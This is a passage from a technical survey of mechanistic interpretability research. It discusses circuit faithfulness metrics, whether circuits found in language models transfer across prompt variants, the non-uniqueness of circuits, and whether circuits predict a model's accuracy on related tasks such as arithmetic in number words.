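Unfaithfulness divides the gap between the circuit and the model by the change in the model's own preference, so the worst scores usually come from a small denominator. If the model's preference for the right verb changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the gap is only 0.20 but unfaithfulness is 20. If the model's preference changes by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.50, the gap is larger, at 0.30, but unfaithfulness is only 0.375. In their data, the worst scores came mostly from prompts where the model's preference barely changed, while the gap tended to be larger on prompts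 where the model's preference changed a lot.

Weak responses also give bad scores because, as the response weakens, the contributions of the most important edges shrink much more than those of the minor edges. A circuit with a fixed number of edges then captures a smaller share of the total. Wu, Tonin and Cevher call this selective contribution scaling.

This removes one apparent kind of transfer failure. Rai and colleagues had the same problem with entity-binding prompts that used coloured boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the denominator was so close to zero that the noise floor reached about 1.22, and they had to exclude the pair. A near-zero denominator doesn't explain uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's results, though, because KL divergence has no such denominator.

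### Families of prompts

Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find. A researcher can test only some of the countless ways to phrase a task, and the model may use a different circuit for an untested phrasing. Editing a task circuit would then not reliably change the model's behaviour on new phrasings.

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also find no single IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M or Gemma-2 2B, but they argue that prompts fall into families with similar circuits. They represent each family by the circuit with the smallest average distance from the others in the family.

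Their method, ACC++, needs no corrupted prompts. When a head attends from one token to another, ACC++ searches for the earlier components that caused it to. It splits the head's query-key matrix into separate directions and treats what each earlier component writes along each direction as a possible signal. It then removes the most influential signals one by one until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and the method repeats this process on the earlier heads.

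Franco and colleagues ran this on 3,000 prompts, with 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The families depended on the model:

- In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two groups according to which name came first, whatever the wording.
- In Pythia-160M, which is similar in size and design, they grouped mainly by wording.
- In Gemma-2 2B, neither factor gave clean groups.

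The proposal works very well for GPT-2 small, where two representatives summarise 30 kinds of prompt. It is much less useful for Gemma, where a representative would stand for a group with no clear boundary. A larger dataset might show what separates Gemma's prompts, or the prompts might not fall into a small number of families.

A task that can be phrased in endless ways may still use a limited number of circuits. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that their subject–verb templates fell into just two groups. They suggest redefining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, which is close to what Franco and colleagues mean by a family. Both approaches can sort prompts after tracing them, but neither has a principled way to predict which circuit a new wording will use.

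### Which failures count against heads

A failed transfer is evidence against treating a head as a unit only if the head behaves so differently on the new prompts that no single description covers its behavior on both sets. Most of these experiments don't test that. When the IOI circuit for names does badly on letters, the model may be using other heads, or the same heads may be reading from different places. A head's effect can also change because the rest of the network has changed around it. Any of these would be a good reason to stop treating IOI as one mechanism, but not to stop treating heads as units. The entity-binding results don't test this either, because Rai and colleagues scored edges and outputs without checking what the shared heads do. The failures on romantic objects suggest that the circuit is incomplete, and S2 Hacking is a fault in the test.

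Franco and colleagues have the best evidence against treating whole heads as stable units of computation. When they compared circuits by their heads and MLP layers, or by their edges, the families were hard to tell apart. The families became distinct only when they also compared the direction each signal used. So the same heads, with the same connections, can receive different information on different prompts.

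The main example is Name Mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small. When the subject comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because of that mark. When the subject comes second, 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The combined signals reaching the head's query in the two cases point in partly opposite directions.

The original account predicts part of this difference, because the S-Inhibition heads' position signal takes opposite values for the two name orders. A single mechanism that reads one variable could therefore produce some of the separation. The descriptions of the signals suggest that such a mechanism doesn't explain all of it, but language models wrote those descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

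In both cases, head 9.9 still attends to the right name and copies it. Its role stays the same if "role" means only what the head does to the output, but not if it also includes why the head attends to that name. Under the stricter definition, a better unit might be one channel within a head, a single direction along which it compares queries with keys.

However, circuits made of smaller units can vary much more from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task by keeping the top 10% of units, then checked how much of a typical prompt's circuit consisted of units that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. With EAP-IG, the median was 88.6% for heads and MLP layers but only 3.9% for MLP neurons. The 88.6% doesn't measure heads alone, since the circuits in the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP layers, but it is still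 far too high to be chance.

Ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's neurons, which wasn't true of heads and MLP layers. Few neurons were reused across tasks, but this doesn't show that neurons change roles between prompts. A neuron that represents Texas, for example, is needed only on questions about Texas.

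## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

When two sets of prompts give circuits with different edges, this implies different mechanisms only if a search returns much the same edges whenever the mechanism is the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing how common the words in the prompts were while keeping the task fixed.

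### Copying rare and common words

Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the same five words again. The model has to predict the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four bands, grouped by how often the words occur in the model's training text. Each band has 703 lowercase words of matched lengths. A control condition instead draws words from all four bands according to their frequency. In the corrupted prompts, random words from the same band replace the repeated five, so the model has no pattern to continue.

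Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They drew three fresh samples of prompts for each condition, which gave 75 circuits. The four larger models answered at least 92.9% of prompts correctly in every band. Pythia-70M answered 30–67% correctly, so its results are less reliable.

At first the circuits looked specialised. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, a statistically reliable difference. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also bigger. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands scored 71.7% on the rare ones.

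To test whether the extra edges did anything special, the researchers took the edges found in all five conditions (the strict core), added one band's own edges, and measured accuracy on every band.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy gained on own band | Accuracy gained on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
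| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Edges from one band helped on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band, while the same number of random edges added at most 0.028. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits differ without a matching difference in what they compute.

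The paper defines a band's own edges as those found in only one condition. Yet in all five models, these gains equal, to two decimal places, the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The test may therefore have added every edge outside the core. If so, it still shows that the circuits transfer well on average, but it doesn't isolate the edges unique to a band.

Other results do suggest that those unique edges are unimportant. Only about 1% of them appeared in all three samples from their band. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance in the models with more than 70M parameters. The strict core recovered only 67% in Pythia-160M and 14% in Pythia-1.4B.

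A small accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 remained on the original band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the use of corrupted activations, because it vanished when they replaced ablated activations with zeros and was not significant when they used averages. This explanation is weak, and a little real specialisation is still possible. With zeros, the three largest models did barely better than chance, so there was almost nothing left to compare. With averages, the advantage in those models grew to between 0.05 and 0.07, although the results were too noisy to be significant.

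They also ran an interchange test that doesn't depend on ACDC. They copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band, to within 0.004. But the swap worked best late in the network, and in three of the five models at the last layer, when the residual stream presumably holds the answer itself. The test therefore shows that the model represents rare and common answers in the same form, but two different mechanisms could produce that form.

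### A model with two rules

A negative result like this is only convincing if the same tests can detect a difference that does exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determined which rule applied. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came after it. The other was to ignore the rest of the context and look the token up in a memorised table.

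Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised rule, and ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. The ablations therefore established, without any circuit search, that each of these six models had two mechanisms.

ACDC and the transfer test detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, and circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from circuit size alone. Each circuit scored 99.9% on its own rule and 57.7% on the other, which is not far above guessing between the two rules' answers. Edges specific to one rule did not help on the other.

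This makes the copying result much more credible, but the case is easy because one rule depends on attention and the other on MLPs. Two mechanisms in a pretrained model might share most of their components, which would make them much harder to tell apart.

A smaller replication used subject–verb agreement, with prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", which calls for "are". Circuits again transferred well between frequency bands. A circuit's advantage on its original band was at most 0.019, and was statistically reliable only in Pythia-410M. Edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered between 99.6% and 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy. However, circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as repeated circuits from one band, so there was little apparent specialisation to explain. The replication is more useful for explaining why the copying circuits for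 rare words transferred better. In the agreement task, the circuits for rare words were not consistently bigger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. This supports the researchers' view that the asymmetry in copying came from circuit size.

The study's transfer test could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The study also kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, and didn't look at features inside a component. If a model used the same edge at different positions for rare and common words, the transfer test would miss it. A follow-up check did find that the positions where shared edges mattered differed very slightly but reliably between bands.

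One clear effect of frequency was that the models settled on rare words later, 78–90% of the way through their layers, compared with 61–72% for common words. The circuits reproduced this delay, so two kinds of prompt can differ in how the computation proceeds across layers even when their circuits are interchangeable.

### Keeping a component or keeping an edge

The evidence that the strict core is incomplete depends on how strict the test is. Edge-level evaluation keeps clean activations only on the circuit's edges. Source-level evaluation keeps them on all outgoing edges of any component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit, including edges the search rejected.

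The toy network with output A + 3B shows the difference. Suppose the circuit includes the path from A through B but omits the direct edge from A to the output. Edge-level evaluation corrupts the omitted edge, and the circuit scores 0.75. Source-level evaluation restores that edge because the circuit includes A's edge to B, so the same circuit scores 1 even though it still lacks the direct edge.

In the Pythia models, the strict core's accuracy was 12–62% at the edge level and 51–99% at the source level. The gap reached 85 percentage points in Pythia-1.4B. But the full circuits already did well at the edge level (88% on average in Pythia-1.4B), so source-level evaluation could not have inflated their scores nearly as much.

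Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a difference in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of edges but got their 87% score by testing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues kept only the specified edges at the specified positions, the median score was well over 100%. Keeping extra edges can lower a score, because they can carry harmful as well as helpful information. Edge-level evaluation therefore isn't always harsher than testing whole heads, but it is the only one of the two that checks the claimed edges.

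Other choices also changed the IOI score. It fell when Miller and colleagues used corrupted activations instead of average activations, and rose when they calculated a percentage for each prompt before averaging. Some combinations would have given a score above 100% or below 0%, and Wang and colleagues might then have found a different circuit.

A clear example is a compiled Tracr model that calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One edge into its attention head carries only position information, which is the same for every input of a given length. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another input of the same length therefore changes nothing, so a search that patches this way leaves the edge out. Replacing it with zeros destroys the position information, so a search that uses zeros has to keep the edge. Both circuits are correct, and the model, program and prompts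 are the same. The circuits differ because only the second search counts working out positions as part of the task.

### Too many perfect circuits

Researchers can check every possible circuit in a very small network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

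They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A network can compute XOR in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true but not both, or it could check separately for each of the two input combinations that make XOR true. On average, each perfect circuit had about 536 interpretations that fit its activations.

Starting from an algorithm did not single out one mechanism either. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables when the researchers swapped activations between inputs. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange scores, including some for each algorithm, even though a perfect interchange score is a stricter standard than faithfulness.

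As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models also use the same weights for many tasks, which might limit the number of interpretations, but they are vastly larger.

These counts probably exaggerate the number of interesting alternatives. If a perfect circuit stays perfect after a useless neuron is added, the count includes both versions. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. XOR has only four basic inputs, so a circuit can easily reproduce its answers. The result still shows that a perfect score doesn't guarantee uniqueness, and gives a reason to expect searches to return different circuits for the same computation.

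Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had already shown that published circuits contain edges they don't need. They set three strict tests:

- The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.
- With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
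- Every edge should matter more than an edge from an irrelevant path added at random.

Two compiled circuits passed all three tests. A small induction circuit passed the last two, and a circuit for Python docstrings passed only the last. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three, though they were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit with little effect. Two Greater-Than circuits could therefore differ in many edges and still do the same thing.

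### Variation between prompts and variation from the search

Nobody can list every circuit in a larger model, but researchers can repeat a search and see how much the result changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the exact patching effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. Because these effects were exact, better estimation would not remove this variation. With EAP's approximate scores, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation added a good deal of noise.

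They then resampled the prompts 100 times and searched again with EAP-IG. Across three tasks and three models, pairs of the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average. Paraphrasing the prompts gave an average overlap of 0.80. New wording therefore seems to change the circuit less than a new sample does, though the two averages cover different tasks because they didn't paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts.

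Changing the search settings had an even larger effect. For Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10. Their overlap was only 0.09, yet each disagreed with the model's answer on about 20% of prompts. The same comparison on IOI is much less informative, because most of those circuits disagreed with the model about 69% of the time, too often to count as alternative explanations of its behavior.

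Méloux and colleagues distinguish non-identifiability from instability. Non-identifiability means that even unlimited data would not pick out one circuit. Instability means that repeating the search gives different circuits, which can also happen because the sample is small or the scores are noisy. Instability therefore does not prove non-identifiability. Better methods can reduce some instability, as the CEAP scores in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* did. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8, a threshold few circuits in this literature would meet.

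### Reconciling this with the failures to transfer

Rai, Geva and Yao found that circuits often fail on other versions of a task, which seems to contradict Bayat Makou and colleagues. The table compares the overlap between conditions with the overlap from repeating the search on a single condition.

| Comparison | Overlap between conditions | Overlap when repeating one condition | Do the circuits work on each other's prompts? |
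|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and common words, Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | 0.39 | Mostly |
| Copying with and without distracting words, Pythia-160M | 0.54 | 0.59 | Mostly |
| Two rules trained into small models | 0.21 | 0.79 | No |
| Rai and colleagues' seven pairs that failed in both directions | 0.30–0.48 | 0.58 | No |

Circuits with an overlap of 0.37 transfer broadly in the first row, but the same overlap falls within the range for failed transfer in the last. Raw overlap therefore can't be used to decide whether two circuits do the same thing. The drop from the repeat value is more informative, and in these four cases it is much larger where transfer fails. Even so, a large drop is only a warning sign, because among Rai and colleagues' other pairs, overlap was almost the same whether circuits transferred in both directions or only one.

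Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies score transfer. In the second row, the circuit found without distracting words scored 82.7% on its own prompts and 80.4% on the standard ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues compare these two numbers, so the circuit seems to lose almost nothing. Rai and colleagues would compare 80.4% with the 92.4% that the standard circuit scored on the same prompts. They measured faithfulness rather than accuracy, but a shortfall this large would probably count as a failure under their rule. The standard circuit does transfer in the other direction. It scored 88.9% on prompts without distracting words, higher than the 82.7% scored by the circuit found on those prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues would therefore report nearly perfect transfer, while Rai and colleagues would report transfer in only one direction.

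The copying rule is the same with or without distracting words, so one-way transfer is weak evidence of a second mechanism. The search may have kept fewer edges on the easier prompts. This could explain some of the 86 one-way results that Rai and colleagues found, particularly where one variant was harder than the other.

The failures in both directions are much harder to dismiss, because if one circuit were just an incomplete version of the other, the more complete one should work on both sets of prompts. The circuit for the first box in a list also did far worse on questions about the eighth box than the eighth box's own circuit did, and that gap is much larger than any measured search noise.

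Bayat Makou and colleagues changed how common the words were but kept the rule and the prompt layout the same. Rai and colleagues changed sentence structure, the number of items and the position of the answer, any of which might require different steps. We therefore can't conclude from the frequency result that templates whose circuits fail to transfer also share a mechanism. The result does show that different edges are not enough evidence of different mechanisms, and that researchers need to test each circuit on the other's prompts.

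Even that test has limits, because a large circuit can contain two mechanisms, and a search can drop a redundant head that the model needs on the new prompts. The evidence for two mechanisms would be strong if each circuit failed on the other's prompts and an intervention damaged one behaviour but not the other, as in the models with two rules.

### Whether edges are the wrong unit

If circuits with different edges are interchangeable, the problem may lie partly in the edges and partly in the search. Suppose a head performs its function whenever its input reaches 3, and five earlier components each contribute 1. A search for the smallest faithful circuit can keep any three of the five edges, which gives ten equally good circuits. Two of them may share only one edge, for an overlap of 0.2. The search chooses arbitrarily among these circuits, but each edge it keeps is needed for the input to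 reach 3 in that circuit. It is a mistake to assign each edge its own role, because the head only needs a large enough total.

In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of a band's edges appeared in all three of its circuits, yet the circuits worked almost equally well on one another's prompts. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked edges by their EAP-IG scores, 59–84% of the edges unique to a band fell below the cut-off for a circuit of that size. The edges in the strict core, which every circuit shares, ranked well above it. So the search's choices are most arbitrary among edges of marginal importance.

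The core is much more stable, with between 57% and 82% of its edges appearing in all three extractions. Removing a circuit while leaving every other edge in place reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to 0.44% or less for the other six. If the model had a completely separate second route for copying, some accuracy should have survived. This evidence is not conclusive, because corrupting a circuit can also push a model towards wrong answers. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether the models contain several independent pathways, and say that finding out would require ablating multiple circuits.

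Heads look more stable than single edges here. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attended from the last position to the word to be copied were in the strict core. The large source-level scores are a misleading measure of the core's edges, but they show that the core's components can do most of the task if they keep all their connections. This is consistent with the components being stable and many of the connections between them being replaceable.

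But this is only modest support for heads as units. The core contained 48–91% of the circuits' components, so keeping all of those components' outputs restores a large part of the network. A head also counts as shared if just one of its edges is shared, and Franco and colleagues' results suggest that a head can receive different signals along the same edges.

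## Whether a known circuit predicts performance on related tasks

A perfectly faithful circuit gives the same answers as the model, including the wrong ones, so measuring faithfulness on new prompts, as Rai, Geva and Yao did across task variants, can't show whether the model will do well on them. To forecast performance, a researcher would leave the model intact, find the circuit it uses on a task it can do, and try to predict which related problems it will get right. Merullo and colleagues came close to this with their Colored Objects intervention. They used the IOI circuit to identify heads that could repair the other task, but they had to change the model.

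### Arithmetic in digits and in words

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 base models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in four formats. The same problem could appear as "44 + 22 =" or in English, Spanish or Italian words. Each prompt included one solved example in the same format.

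They found a circuit of MLP neurons for each model and format:

1. Pair each problem with a copy that has its signs flipped, such as 44 − 22.
2. Record the model's own answers to both, and measure how strongly it prefers its answer to the original. Rescale this preference to be 0 on the flipped prompt and 1 on the original.
3. Run the flipped prompt and use attribution patching to estimate how much each neuron at the last token would raise the preference if it took its value from the original prompt.
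4. Average each neuron's scores over all the problems and keep the top 1%.

The method scores neurons by the model's own answers because the models are usually wrong in the verbal formats. Scoring by the correct answer would find neurons that could produce it, but the model may not rely on those neurons.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
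|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

In every model, formats with more overlap were easier. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate in English and Spanish. This second result is weaker than it looks, because there are only 13 models and a generally better model could have both higher overlap and higher accuracy. In Italian, most models did so badly that there was little variation in accuracy to predict.

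Predictions about single problems avoid the differences between models. For each problem, de Varda and colleagues calculated its loading on the numeric circuit S:

$$\text{loading} = \sum_{i \in S} \left(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\right)\nabla_i M$$

where x is the original prompt, x′ the flipped one, aᵢ a neuron's activation, and M the rescaled preference. A loading of 0.3 means that restoring the numeric circuit's neurons should move the preference about 30% of the way back to its original value. Correct answers had significantly higher loadings in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian, with median correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4.

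Attribution patching only approximates the effect of patching, so they also patched the neurons directly. The share of the preference restored by patching was positively correlated with accuracy in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and the correlation was much larger than for random neurons. The numeric circuit therefore affects the verbal answers, at least under patching.

### Low engagement and high engagement

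The model almost always got a problem wrong when the problem barely engaged the numeric circuit. It was more likely to be right when the circuit was strongly engaged, but it still often failed. This pattern is expected if the circuit performs only one of the necessary steps. To answer "forty-four plus twenty-two", the model also has to read the number words and write the answer, and it can fail at either step.

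But part of the asymmetry comes from how hard the verbal formats are. Someone who predicted that the median model would fail every Italian problem would be right 93% of the time. Outcomes are also most uncertain when the chance of success is 50%, so any useful predictor will seem less certain as accuracy rises from zero towards 50%. A better test would use a format in which models usually succeed. de Varda and colleagues built samples in which 80% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were correct, and loading still predicted correctness, but they report only correlations for these samples.

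They also compared loading with other predictors in Llama-3.1-8B, including two probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations to predict whether it will be correct. Loading needs no labels, and it did at least as well as both probes, which were trained on 2,000 labelled numeric problems. However, probes often do badly after changes like this one from digits to words, and probes trained on verbal problems might have done better.

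The other predictors measured the model's confidence. The best was entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The table shows how much of the variation in correctness each accounts for.

| Format | Loading | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Entropy is at least as good in every format and much better in Spanish, and it takes a single forward pass. Loading does add some information that the other predictors lack, but some of this might be problem difficulty, because the comparison doesn't control for the number of digits or terms.

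de Varda and colleagues suggest using the method wherever a model is much stronger in one format, as with Python and less common programming languages. If a problem in OCaml barely engaged the model's Python circuit, one would expect the model to fail. If it engaged the circuit strongly, one would expect better odds but not success. The researcher would still need a suitable altered version of each problem and the model's answers to both versions, so the method is more useful for flagging likely errors than for forecasting them before the model answers.

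### What the low overlap means for units

An overlap of 0.145 between two circuits of equal size means they share about 25% of their neurons. The share is about 14% for Spanish and 13% for Italian. Random circuits would share 1%, so these overlaps are well above chance, but most of the numeric circuit's neurons are absent from each verbal circuit.

The cut-off could explain part of the difference. A neuron that just misses the top 1% in English counts as unshared, but it still adds to the loading of English problems. Some of the neurons may also help write the answer as digits or words, since all the scores come from the last token. De Varda and colleagues don't report how much two numeric circuits from different sets of problems would overlap, so it is unclear how far 0.145 falls below the overlap that repeating the search would give.

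Loading is a sum over thousands of neurons, so it can predict success even if few of them have a stable role. In Llama-3.1-8B, circuits from any of the four formats predicted correctness in every other format, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53. This fits the researchers' suggestion that all four formats use a common arithmetic circuit to different degrees. A next step would be to calculate the loading separately for the shared and unshared neurons. If the shared quarter accounted for nearly all of the predictive power, the case that those neurons do the same arithmetic in each format would be much stronger.

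How well a circuit predicts performance also depends on which problems it was found on. A numeric circuit found only on problems that Llama-3.1-8B got right predicted verbal accuracy as well as the full numeric circuit did, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.38. One found only on problems it got wrong barely predicted verbal accuracy, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.11. This supports the idea that the computation behind correct answers carries over to verbal problems, although the second circuit was probably noisier because it was found on only 400 problems, compared with 1,600 for the first.

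Researchers can predict a model's behaviour well without finding the parts that do the computation. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule a small model would follow on unfamiliar ones, even in cases where ablation left the model's behaviour unchanged. De Varda and colleagues have stronger evidence from patching, but they admit that they can't infer what computation their neurons support. Their study is therefore good evidence that a group of neurons matters in several formats, but weak evidence that each neuron is a unit of computation.

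### Circuits that stay the same within a task

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids choosing a cut-off by giving every edge a score. The score c(e) is the average damage from ablating edge e, which Sun estimates with EAP-IG. Two versions of a task have similar circuits if they rank the edges in a similar order. A model is stable on the whole task if

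$$\inf_{S}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\left[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\right] > \varepsilon$$

where S is a way of dividing the task into subtasks, s and s′ are two of those subtasks, and ρ is the rank correlation between their edge scores. The average similarity must therefore exceed ε for every division the researcher considers.

Sun divided addition in Gemma-2-2B into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. Linking subtasks whose correlation was at least 0.6 gave roughly five groups. Problems with the longer number first fell into different groups from those with it second, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two orders.

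Within a group, accuracy changed smoothly as the numbers got longer. Sun fitted curves to two groups with an R² above 0.99, but each curve had three adjustable parameters and only about eight points to fit, so the close fit is not very impressive. If the edges ranked much the same for nine-digit addition as for eight-digit addition, accuracy should continue along the same trend. If not, results on shorter numbers would be a poor guide. Sun didn't test this on held-out subtasks, so the evidence shows that circuits and accuracy change together, but not that one can be used to predict the other.

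Different circuits for related subtasks don't always mean worse performance. Sun also gave phi-1.5 logical expressions to evaluate. When the expressions contained only "not", adding parentheses could not change the answer, yet the circuits differed and performance fell by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", parentheses could change the answer, and the circuits differed again, but performance held up. A researcher therefore has to know whether two subtasks should use the same procedure before using circuit stability to predict performance.

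Another problem is that different edges can do the same job. Sun accepts this but argues that a model with duplicate mechanisms should generalise less well, because it is more complex. The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found count against this argument, because they overlapped little but worked almost equally well on each other's prompts. Sun also says it is unclear how stability would change if the researcher divided the network into different parts, so these results can't show that heads and MLP layers are the right parts to use.

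High similarity may also mean only that every circuit contains the same general-purpose parts. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) correct for this in image classifiers. They take the similarity between circuits for the same class in different styles of image, then subtract the similarity between circuits for different classes. Across 48 classifiers, the resulting score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on unfamiliar styles, compared with 0.58 for a common method based on activations. But the classifiers had four different architectures and four training objectives, and ranking such varied models is easier than predicting how one model will do on a particular new task.

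### Predicting from a variable

A forecast can also use a subspace that holds one variable of an algorithm. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used DAS to find such subspaces in the residual stream of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For IOI, the variable was the position of the correct name. They patched the variable's value from a new prompt into several prompts the model answered correctly. If the patched model usually gave the answer the algorithm predicts, they predicted that the model would also answer the new prompt correctly.

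This was the best method on 8 of 10 changes to the prompts. When the IOI names came from another language, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. The method scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 99.7% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the best confidence measure. The result suggests that the method will work on untested versions of IOI wherever the model still computes the position variable in the same form. It also gives some support to treating subspaces as units, because the same subspace remained useful on prompts that were not used to find it.

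However, some subspaces in earlier layers controlled the answer almost perfectly when patched but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these variables easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. The asymmetry in arithmetic is similar, since the model can fail even when the circuit works correctly.

The advantage may not extend to all models. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked models to judge whether programs were correct and tried to predict when those judgements were right. When the programming language changed, a classifier that used the DAS subspace beat the best method without it for Qwen3-Coder-30B, but only by 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier had no consistent advantage for gpt-oss-20b or when the benchmark changed.

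### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

A researcher who describes a circuit as an algorithm is using a simplified version of the model to make predictions. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how well such versions predict the original's behavior. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the second-layer head attends to the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

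One of their two main simplifications of this head kept only the few directions along which its queries and keys varied most on the training data. With four directions, the simplified model agreed with the original almost perfectly on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so anyone using the simplified model to predict the original's behavior would have expected failures that didn't happen.

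The other simplification made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token. This doesn't depend on the training data, and it worked well on new patterns. But on strings nested more deeply than any in training, the simplified model did slightly better than the original, which was about 75% accurate, so it overestimated the original's performance. At these depths, the original could attend most to the right bracket and still fail because it also attended too much to others. Saying that the head "attends to the last unmatched bracket" is therefore true, but doesn't explain some of its errors.

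Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on Java and tested on other programming languages, especially for closing brackets and repeated names. For repeated names, simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on another language. The gap was small for spaces and keywords, and more deeply nested Java showed no clear gap. On an untried task, a simplified account is therefore likely to be least reliable where the model has to find and use a particular earlier token, as it does in IOI.

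They simplified one head at a time in small models and didn't test circuits found by patching. But a circuit with everything else set to its average value is also a simplified model fitted to particular data, so it could easily have the same problem.

### When written reasoning takes another route

A circuit may also predict only one way of answering. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, studied models that take images as well as text. They showed a model two images with the same pattern, such as a small, a large and a small object. It then had to choose between new objects in that pattern and familiar objects in a different one. In Gemma-4-26B, activation patching found a few heads that supported choosing the matching pattern. The researchers set the strongest ones to zero and ran 60 tests in each condition:

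| Heads set to zero | Matching pattern chosen, direct answer | Matching pattern chosen, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The strongest | 86.7% | 100% |
| The three strongest | 50.0% | 100% |

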